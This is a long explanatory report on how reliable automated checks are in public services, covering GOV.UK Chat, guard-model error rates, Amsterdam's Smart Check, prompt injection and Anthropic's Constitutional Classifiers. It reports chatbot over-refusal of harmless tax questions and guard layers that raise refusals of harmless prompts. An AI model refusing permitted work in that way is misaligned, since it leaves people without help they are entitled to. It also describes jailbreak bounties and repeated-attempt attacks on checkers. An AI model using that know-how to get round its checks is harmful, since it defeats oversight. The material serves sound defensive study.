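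The service answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the questions it answered, about 79% of people with a suitable question got an accurate answer, and the rest got a flawed answer or none.

GDS also reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the service useful and 64% were satisfied with it. Those percentages probably come from very few people, because GDS lists only 45 survey responses for the app study.

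Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a commentary on the launch, notes that the 90% average doesn't show whether the errors fall on trivial questions or on ones about tax, visas and benefits. It also quotes Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, who told The Times that the service was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's report doesn't support that claim. It compares the service with consumer AI assistants, which scored lower on questions about government, but not with helpline staff.

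### Zero successes in 508 attempts

GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts in the two pilots, about one for every 52 questions, and reports that its safeguards prevented all of them. This doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. Suppose each attempt had the same probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no successes would then be:

P(no successes) = (1 − p)⁵⁰⁸

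This falls below 5% once *p* is above about 0.59%. The "rule of three", a statistical shortcut for such cases, divides three by the number of attempts, which here gives 0.6%. If the 508 attempts were a random sample of those the service will face, the true success rate would probably be below 0.6%, or about one in 170.

But the people who tried to jailbreak a pilot are not a representative sample of determined attackers. Many were probably just curious, while a determined attacker can study each refusal and try again. Before the second pilot, the government's AI Security Institute and a separate security assessment both tested the service's defences. DSIT reports that both found the service resilient overall but warned that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail.

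The 508 attempts were also made on two different systems. The minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra confirmed in a parliamentary answer of October 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), that earlier versions had used OpenAI's models and that the current phase was testing Claude. GDS doesn't divide the 508 between the pilots. If attempts were as common per question in both, only about 51 were made on the Claude version, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6%. Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in March 2026 that the system had prevented every attempt in the October 2025 pilot, but she gave no number in the part of her answer on security.

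The bigger problem is that GDS doesn't explain in its report how it identified the attempts. It refers readers to an earlier post, *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), but it published that post in the month the first pilot began, so the post can't describe the count. In the post, GDS wrote that it had already encountered jailbreaking in internal testing and that jailbreaking remained possible.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) has several tools that could have produced the number. The jailbreak check classifies each question, and the team's administration system highlights malicious use. GDS also has a private repository, *govuk-chat-monitoring*, for identifying unintended responses.

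If GDS counted only the questions that the jailbreak check rejected, its record was bound to be perfect. It would have missed any attempt that fooled the check, and counted innocent questions rejected by mistake as prevented attacks. The result would be much stronger evidence if people, or a separate system, had searched all the conversations for attempts without relying on the check's verdicts. At best, the figure shows that casual attempts rarely work.

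### Wrong answers that pass every check

When the service launched in May 2026, The Times reported concerns about its answers on tax. According to Public Sector Network, someone asked how a rise in income from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect their eligibility for tax-free childcare. The service reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level.

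There is a limit of £100,000 on expected "adjusted net income". A person on exactly £100,000 would still qualify, so the conclusion may have been right. But adjusted net income isn't the same as salary, and a small amount of interest on savings could take this person over the limit. The reported answer didn't include the limit or a question about other income.

Horton (2026, *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*) identifies the critic as the tax expert Dan Neidle, who also objected to an answer about capital gains tax. DSIT rejected the criticism, telling National Technology News that the service had given appropriate responses to Neidle's questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). That claim is easier to defend for the conclusion about childcare than for the explanation, which would mislead a parent who expected a bonus.

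LITRG found a clearer error when it asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The service answered that none would be due, but tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could owe a large sum. LITRG's small sample suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%. Some answers were good. When asked about £5,000 of bank interest, the service gave the correct threshold for registering for a tax return and mentioned other circumstances that might matter.

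The wrong answers got through the output check because they contained no personal data or political rhetoric and didn't encourage anything illegal. That check is mainly a content filter and a policy check, and catching these errors required a verification check that looks for missing conditions. GDS uses language models to judge whether answers agree with the guidance, but it describes this as part of development. Once the service is running, automated monitoring flags possible problems for people to review, which may happen after the user has acted.

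A verification check would also have limits. If it received only the passages the search had found, and the search had missed the page on gifts, those passages would provide no basis for flagging the answer about the house.

The service has also refused questions that seem harmless. Which?, a consumer organisation, asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and didn't get an answer, even after rewording the question. The service twice replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, it replied that its answer didn't meet its content guidelines because it might be unclear or misleading or might amount to professional advice. The first two refusals probably came from the router and the third from the output check.

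These refusals may follow GDS's rules, since the service isn't supposed to give advice. But GOV.UK publishes general guidance on inheritance tax, and a user who wanted a summary of it got nothing. The service also gave a wrong answer about the house, on the same broad subject. A stricter output check would probably produce more refusals without catching errors like that one, because the rules don't test for them.

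Some omissions are even harder to detect because every sentence in the answer can be true. When Which? asked about tax on rental income, the service correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free, but didn't mention that a landlord must choose between this allowance and deducting actual expenses. A taxpayer who relies on such an answer is still responsible for paying the right amount.

### Speed and streaming

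In the pilots, answers took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS attributes this to a trade-off between speed and accuracy in the latest models, and doesn't say how much of the wait comes from the checks. A full answer requires at least four calls to a language model: the jailbreak check, the router, the answer and the output check. The jailbreak check could in principle run at the same time as the router. The output check can't start until the answer is written, so its full running time adds to the wait.

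Users would like faster answers. GDS showed 144 people answers at four speeds and in three response modes, and satisfaction rose when answers seemed to arrive sooner. One option, streaming, shows the first words while the model is still writing the rest. It tested well, but GDS says it would first have to redesign some of its safeguards, which it expects to be a substantial job.

The current output check needs the complete answer, so with streaming the user would have read part of it before the check began. GDS could check each sentence as it arrives, but this would take many more model calls and each check would have less context. In the heating answer, for example, the first sentence told the pensioner that there was nothing to pay back, and the advice to check the threshold came later. A check of the first sentence alone might block an answer that would have gone on to give the necessary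 warning. If the sentence passed and the warning never came, the user would already have read the misleading part.

GDS could also stream the answer and withdraw it if the final check failed. This would protect users poorly, since they could still act on what they had read or take a screenshot before it disappeared. GDS could instead delay the stream by a few sentences, so that the check always had some context. That would lose part of the gain in speed, and the beginning of an answer would still be checked without the end, which might contain a condition that the beginning needed.

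### From the app to the website

GDS released the service quietly on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS reported the same level of performance as in its recent pilot. GDS had planned to start testing ways to bring the service to the GOV.UK website later in 2026, but as of December 2026 it appears to have announced a general release only in the app. The official guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat*, calls the service experimental and tells users to double-check its answers.

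GDS is also working on ways to pass users to a department's support staff, which would help when an answer depends on facts the service doesn't have. It is experimenting with AI agents that complete tasks for users. An agent that submitted a childcare application would need a check on that action, because the existing output check covers only text.

For now, users do much of the checking. New users see three screens before their first question, one of which reminds them that AI makes mistakes and asks them to check answers against the linked sources. The Government Digital Service (GDS) explains in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) that it wants to be open about the "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy". One in ten answers fell short on GDS's own strict measure.

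## How often checks err, and whom the errors fall on

Before relying on a check, an agency needs to know its miss rate and false-alarm rate, both of which are missing for GOV.UK Chat's output check. The agency also needs to know how common bad cases are, because if they are rare, a check with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm.

### What it means to trust a check

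Here, trusting a check means relying on it for a stated use and having good evidence for doing so. A filter might deserve trust for hiding insults from the staff who read the farm subsidy inbox, but not for choosing which farmers a fraud investigator should visit.

How often a check errs is a separate question from how people feel about it. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, in which offering a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. Their distrust doesn't show that any particular check is inaccurate, and people could also trust a check that often errs.

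Whether an agency can justifiably rely on a check depends on four things. The check has to be accurate on the ordinary cases the service receives. If it returns scores, they should be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases scored 0.9 really are bad. The examples used to train and test it should be labeled according to the policy the agency intends. And a spelling mistake or a reworded instruction shouldn't change its verdict. Many checks do well on one of these and badly on another.

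### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 messages a month and should stop 1,000 of them. Its check catches 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. It therefore makes 950 correct stops and 50 misses. But 1% of the other 999,000 messages is 9,990 false alarms, so the share of stops that are right is:

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

About ten of the check's flags are wrong for every one that is right, because legitimate messages far outnumber the rest. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to software that looks for hackers in a computer system's activity records. Axelsson assumed a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, the software would have to catch all 20 and wrongly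 flag no more than about one record in 100,000. If it caught all 20 but wrongly flagged one record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Axelsson's numbers were assumptions, but the arithmetic applies to any rare event. Axelsson also believed that if most alarms were false, a security officer would soon learn to ignore all of them, including the real ones.

A pass from the example check is much more reliable than a stop. Only 50 of the 989,060 messages it passes are bad, or about one in 20,000. The value of the check therefore depends heavily on how the service handles stops. If officials read every stopped message, they have 10,940 to read each month instead of a million, which at a minute each is a little more than one full-time job. If the service refuses those messages without reading them, it turns away nearly 10,000 people a month who did nothing wrong.

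### Moving the threshold

The table quantifies the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The middle row is the example above, and the other two show what might happen with a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Bad messages caught | Legitimate messages stopped | Misses | False alarms | Stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99% | 3% | 10 | 29,970 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
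| 0.7 | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches another 150 bad messages and stops another 8,991 legitimate ones, or about 60 for each extra catch. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 stops about 500 legitimate messages for each extra catch. That may be acceptable if the bad messages are death threats and a false alarm means a short delay, but it's hard to justify for rude language.

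Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, writes this trade-off as a formula for the average cost per message:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of messages that are bad, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one miss. If λ is 1, the example service would do better without the check, making 1,000 errors a month instead of 10,040. With the threshold at 0.5, the check is worth having only if a miss is at least ten or eleven times as bad as a false alarm. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore judging, perhaps unknowingly, how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

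False alarms also build up across checks. If five checks each stop 1% of legitimate messages, and their errors are independent, the share that at least one of them stops is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

That is about 49,000 messages a month in the example. Real checks tend to make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the total, but many also have error rates much higher than 1%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often 100 harmless prompts went unanswered by a language model. The unprotected model refused 8%. With a guard model added, 26% went unanswered. An added instruction that primed the model to refuse raised the figure to 39%, although no filter had stopped anything. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that look harmful, 86% went unanswered with the same instruction.

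### What recent tests found

Hu compared learned checkers on about 1,400 items from seven existing datasets, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each checker had to flag an item or leave it alone. These are the results for some of the general-purpose language models:

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% |
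| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% |

Llama flagged almost everything, including a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo passed a statement with no slurs or swear words that said disabled children shouldn't be allowed in public schools.

An ordinary inbox would probably produce fewer false alarms than these datasets, because some of them contain harmless items chosen to be confusing. Most of the models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the table is a poor guide to what the best current models can do. It better shows how much two models of similar size can differ, which is useful because small models are what an agency can afford to run on every message.

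Hu also tested four models trained specifically for checking. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it wasn't designed to catch many of those items.

Other tests of the same products give different results. *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guard models, found that the ShieldGemma family wrongly flagged safe content much more often than it missed unsafe content. This suggests that ShieldGemma is too strict, whereas Hu's results suggest that it is too lenient. PolyGuard-8B probably has the best balance that *TRACE* reports for prompts, missing 9.58% of unsafe ones and flagging 9.11% of safe ones. At those rates, fewer than 1% of the stops in the million-message example would be correct.

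Some checkers do better on harmless text that contains alarming words. XSTest, a standard test of this, includes questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a checker called Arbiter wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

These percentages depend on the accuracy of the labels behind them. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviews its own checker's false alarms and finds some real mistakes, such as flagging the figurative use of "burn it down". But other supposed false alarms were prompts about covert poisoning or soliciting violence, which the dataset had labelled safe. A checker's developers have an obvious reason to blame the labels, but here the labels do seem to be wrong. For *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues had two clinicians reread 794 mental health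 messages from a dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The clinicians changed 55 of the labels, about 7%, almost equally in both directions. With that many doubtful labels, a test can't show whether a checker is 95% or 99% accurate.

Stability also varies between checkers. Hu reworded the instructions given to four models on three datasets, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the model kept its tendency to flag too much or too little. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed that tendency in four combinations, all involving Gemma or OLMo. Tan and colleagues, who built Singapore's LionGuard 2, added random misspellings, capitals and punctuation to Singlish test messages. LionGuard 2's score fell from 87.1 to 85.6 out of 100, and the score of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2. People often write to government offices in a hurry on a phone, so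 such errors matter even when nobody is trying to deceive the check.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting a check's verdicts into groups with similar confidence. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right, and then average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of cases in group b, and N is the total. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

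All six general-purpose models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a fixed number, T, before converting them into a probability. If the raw score for "unsafe" is 6 points higher than the score for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 0.998. Setting T to 3 shrinks the difference to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction cut the models' calibration error to between about a sixth and a third of its original level.

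The correction doesn't make the model any better at telling good messages from bad, because it keeps every case in the same order of suspicion. Hu's false-alarm and miss rates stayed the same. A checker can be fairly well calibrated and still be of little use. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, but missed more than half of the harmful items. Conversely, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate checkers in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model.

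Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a score of 0.9 is correct on test data where half the messages are bad, so a message with this score is nine times as likely to be bad as good. In the example service, legitimate messages outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so the same score gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of less than 1% that the message is bad. An agency that reads "0.9" as "90% certain" would be badly wrong, even though the supplier's calibration figures were correct for the test data. It needs to recalibrate the check on a sample of its own messages.

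Some checkers produce scores that make adjusting the decision threshold nearly useless. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a checker that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were practically zero or one. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore change almost nothing. When the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms, the checker kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of bad cases it catches. A version that gave only a label had smoother scores and an expected calibration error of 4.3%.

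If the scores rank doubtful cases sensibly, an agency can send those cases to people. Hu tested this by removing the half of the items on which each model was least confident. On the rest, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo's fell only to 24.7%, because OLMo was often confident when it was wrong. Officials could not read half of a million messages, so a real service would have to send them a much smaller share and accept a smaller gain.

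### Errors by language

An overall error rate can hide a group for whom the check hardly works. If 5% of harmful messages were in Tamil, and a filter caught only 1% of those but 95% of the rest, it would still catch about 90% overall.

That example isn't far-fetched. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, built a test called RabakBench from 1,341 Singlish texts and translated each into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They ran 13 checkers on it and reported F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of stops that are right:

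F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Five of the results, multiplied by 100, show how much the pattern varies:

| Checker | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

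WildGuard scored 2.3 in Tamil, so it must have caught only about 1% of the harmful texts. Amazon's service (AWS) doesn't support Tamil, according to Tan and colleagues, and it evidently passed almost everything in that language in Chua and colleagues' test. An agency could easily mistake the lack of flagged texts for good behaviour among its Tamil-speaking users.

LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 on the Singlish texts and 66.6 on the Tamil ones. Its other two scores were 87.8 and 78.4, but Tan and colleagues' tables are inconsistent about which is for Chinese and which is for Malay. The other checkers' results suggest that the higher score is for Chinese.

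The scores make the checkers look better than they are, because 76.6% of RabakBench's texts are unsafe. A filter that stopped every message would get an F1 of about 87, higher than any of the 13 checkers and only just below LionGuard 2's best score. RabakBench therefore reveals misses well but false alarms poorly. It may also favour LionGuard 2, because the same three language models labelled both RabakBench and LionGuard 2's training data, so LionGuard 2 could score higher by matching their labelling patterns. Those models agreed only fairly well with human annotators, averaging 0.70 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

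A separate test of hate speech in Singapore's languages, SGHateCheck, shows a similar gap. Tan and colleagues report that LionGuard 2 scored 98.8 in Singlish and 64.5 in Tamil, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 89.6 and 3.8. But Microsoft's filter scored 76.8 and 75.3, so such software can do nearly as well in Tamil as in Singlish.

A check's accuracy depends heavily on its training data. Tan and colleagues got an average F1 of 80.3 when they trained on real Singaporean comments and 45.3 when they trained the same design on public English datasets. Adding Tamil examples translated by a language model made the results worse. The team read the translations and suspected that they had lost either the insult or the context.

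Local speech causes false alarms too. In Singlish, "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) is a common way to express frustration. Chua and colleagues found that most of the checkers treated it as a serious sign of self-harm. Someone who used the phrase while complaining about a form could get a suicide helpline number instead of an answer.

RabakBench's texts come largely from online forums, where people write to each other rather than to a chatbot. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) was designed partly to fill that gap, with prompts and responses written or verified by native speakers of seven Southeast Asian languages. An agency choosing a filter for a chat assistant should prefer evidence from chatbot prompts and responses or, better, test the filter on messages from its own users.

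### When the sender needs help

A farmer's wife might write to the subsidy service that her husband hits her and controls the bank account, and ask whether the payment can go to her instead. A content filter that looks for violence would be right to detect it here, but if the service then refuses the message, it turns away someone asking for help. A psychiatrist's dictated notes could be refused in the same way because they describe a patient's self-harm.

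*GLiGuard* finds that its checker sometimes confuses mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm. Even without this mistake, the service would still need to find messages that mention sensitive subjects so it can treat them differently from abuse. If it missed one, someone in danger could be left without a reply from a person.

Nelson and colleagues tested how well three filters find messages about a crisis. Language models wrote 1,800 messages. Half described crises such as abuse, self-harm, suicide and psychosis, and the rest were about everyday health matters such as appointments and insurance. Two clinicians labelled them all. The last column shows the share of alarms that would be correct if 2% of messages were about a crisis.

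| Filter | Crisis messages caught | Other messages flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's crisis filter | 99.0% | 0.8% | 72% |
| NVIDIA's NeMo filter | 75.9% | 24.4% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 41.9% | 0.1% | 90% |

OpenAI's filter was almost never wrong when it raised an alarm, but it missed more than half of the people in crisis. It caught between 9.7% and 91.6% of them, depending on the type of crisis. Nelson and colleagues expected some of this variation because the two general filters lack categories for some of the crises on the researchers' list. A filter can therefore follow its own policy well and still fail an agency that assumed the policy was different.

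Eight of the nine researchers work for Verily, the health company whose filter did best. The test was also fairly easy, because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and non-crisis messages such as insurance questions are easy to tell apart from them. On 794 human-written messages from NVIDIA's dataset, Verily's filter still caught 98.2% of the crisis messages but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the others. At those rates, if 2% of messages were about a crisis, only about one alarm in eight would be right. OpenAI's filter caught 88.2% of the crisis messages in that set, so its poor result on the first set was probably due in large part to the types of crisis included.

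Nelson and colleagues conclude that people have to review the alarms. For the subsidy service, this means a separate category for people at risk, with a low threshold and a different consequence. An alarm could immediately show the sender an emergency number and put the message at the front of an official's queue. A false alarm would then take a minute of the official's time and barely inconvenience the sender, so it is reasonable to accept many of them.

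### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A false alarm does much more harm when the check helps decide whom to investigate. Amsterdam built such a check for welfare applications, called Smart Check, and let journalists examine it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents the joint account by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

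Caseworkers in Amsterdam send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more of the real errors. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for the system, says that several employees would examine a flagged application before anyone made a decision. A false alarm therefore led to scrutiny and perhaps a late payment, but not an automatic refusal.

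The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It didn't use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and set the threshold at 0.56.

The training labels recorded earlier investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were also labelled "investigation-worthy", far too many given that caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. If 7% of real applications deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on evenly split data would correspond to a probability of about 9% that an application deserved it.

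The city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, made a related objection in March 2022. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it asked the city to stop. The city had already removed age and some other variables in response to the council's comments, but it went ahead with testing.

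The tests showed that the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently. By how much, and in whose favour, depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

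Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. No adjustment could have removed all of these differences. For any group, the false-alarm rate follows from three other numbers:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × w / (1 − w) × recall

Here p is the share of the group that deserves investigation, and w is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly. The figures in the table imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, going by the investigators' labels. Because p differed between the groups, the city could make w and recall equal for both only by giving them different false-alarm rates. It chose the third measure in the table because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

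On that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city corrected this by changing how much each training example counted. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the others. In new tests the gap almost disappeared, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the change had widened a gap the city hadn't looked for, between full-time parents and everyone else.

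In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers normally did and was no better at finding the applications that should be flagged. The bias had also changed direction. Wrongful flags were now more likely for Dutch applicants than for others, and 22% more likely for women than for men.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, as one would expect from the training data, and says the city could easily have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, since each group had fairly few wrongly flagged people among the 1,600 applications. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the usual screening, leaving nothing to compare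 it with directly.

Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, ended the pilot in November 2023. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on consultants. The public register now lists Smart Check as out of use, although it is still described there as better than a staff member at assessing applications.

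In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article on Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, Hilde Weerts argues that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam's experience largely supports this. The city tested the model on past applications, where mistakes affected no one, and the results didn't hold once the model was screening new ones.

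Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model had wrongly flagged in the pilot. The city promised a report on bias in the human process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

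## Whether a learned checker can be manipulated

As far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to fool Smart Check. Most published error rates also come from cases where people wrote what they would have written anyway. But if a check catches 95% of forged leases, a forger will try to produce one of the 5% it misses.

### The argument from persistence

A sceptic can argue that no learned checker should guard anything valuable:

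1. The checker reads text that an attacker controls.
2. Every learned model gets some inputs wrong.
3. An attacker can search for those inputs.
4. So a determined attacker will get through.

Repetition gives the argument its force. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a checker that stops 99.9% of attacks, *p* is 0.1%:

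| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A checker that misses one manipulation attempt in 1,000 is weak, because a program can send 1,000 messages in a morning. Such a checker would still have about a 60% chance of producing a clean record like GOV.UK Chat's, in which all 508 attempts were prevented.

Real attempts aren't independent. Skilled attackers learn from each refusal, so their chances improve, while others keep varying an idea that can't work. The operator may also notice the attack and repair the weakness. But the formula is still useful because it includes two things a defender can change, the chance of success per attempt and the number of attempts.

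It is hard to dispute that every learned model makes errors, since no checker tested so far has had a miss rate of zero. The claim that the attacker controls the text is plainly true for a content filter, which exists to read what strangers write. But a payment check might receive only an amount and an account number, which leaves little room for persuasion.

### Why prompt injection has no clean fix

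A checker built by prompting a language model is also open to prompt injection. Security staff often compare this with SQL injection, a flaw in which a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text. Programmers now prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, explains that a language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. The model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's document as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions, or mark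 which part of the text is data, but these methods only make an attack less likely to work. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores on known attacks, where 1 is the best possible score. On attacks involving search and calls to other software, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, scored 0.910. Sol scored 1.000 on attacks through connected services. That perfect score is encouraging, but attackers can also use methods that aren't yet known.

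In an NCSC post, David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers. The post therefore advises developers to concentrate on limiting what the system can do, with safeguards that don't depend on a language model, rather than on keeping malicious text out. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase, and of any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection. The post suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

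David C recommends a rule, which came from a discussion between two developers, that a model processing text from someone should have its privileges reduced to that person's. Farmers can't approve their own payments, so under this rule a checker that has just read a farmer's lease shouldn't be able to approve that farmer's payment either. It can still hold a suspicious payment or send it to an official. An attacker who fools the checker then faces whatever scrutiny would have applied without it. The benefit disappears if the agency cuts that other scrutiny because it has a checker.

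### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented effort to reduce the chance of success per attempt comes from Anthropic. Its Constitutional Classifiers stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That is a long way from farm subsidies, but much of the method would work for other subjects. Anthropic built the first version in four steps, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025):

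1. People write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what isn't. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, and explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model trained without the usual refusals writes questions and answers on both sides of the line.
3. Software varies these examples by translating and rewording them and by adding known styles of jailbreak, and a model invents further attacks.
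4. Anthropic trains language models to classify the examples, together with a large set of harmless ones that keep false alarms down.

One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and after every token it estimates whether the finished text will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the answer stops. GOV.UK Chat could use a similar check to stream its answers with some protection against forbidden content, but it wouldn't help with an answer that leaves out a condition.

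The classifier that reads the answer returns only a score, and GOV.UK Chat's jailbreak check returns only one word, so an attacker can only get a wrong verdict from either. That can still be enough if the service releases money based on the verdict.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most forbidden requests in a subject. To qualify, the jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. After what Anthropic estimated was more than 3,000 hours of effort, nobody had got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report looked like a success until Anthropic found that the classifier had correctly flagged the text, but the company's own software had briefly kept sending it.

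The prototype also refused far too many legitimate requests to be practical for public use. Anthropic trained a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks, including kinds it had kept out of the training data. The model refused 14% of these attacks without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing required by 23.7%.

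Those are good results, but the prize-seekers attacked the strict prototype, while the low refusal rate comes from its more lenient successor.

### The 2026 version

Anthropic closed that gap a year later. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that people attacked at length and that also refused very little when Anthropic ran it silently on a month of real traffic.

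Anthropic first had one classifier check the question and answer together, since an answer can look harmless without the question. This was more robust but cost 50% more to run. Anthropic then added a cheaper classifier in front, which passes suspicious conversations to the expensive one. Its false alarms use extra computing time but don't harm users, because it doesn't refuse conversations itself.

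The last change replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a very small classifier attached to the guarded model itself. As Claude writes, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. The probe takes a weighted sum of them and turns it into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

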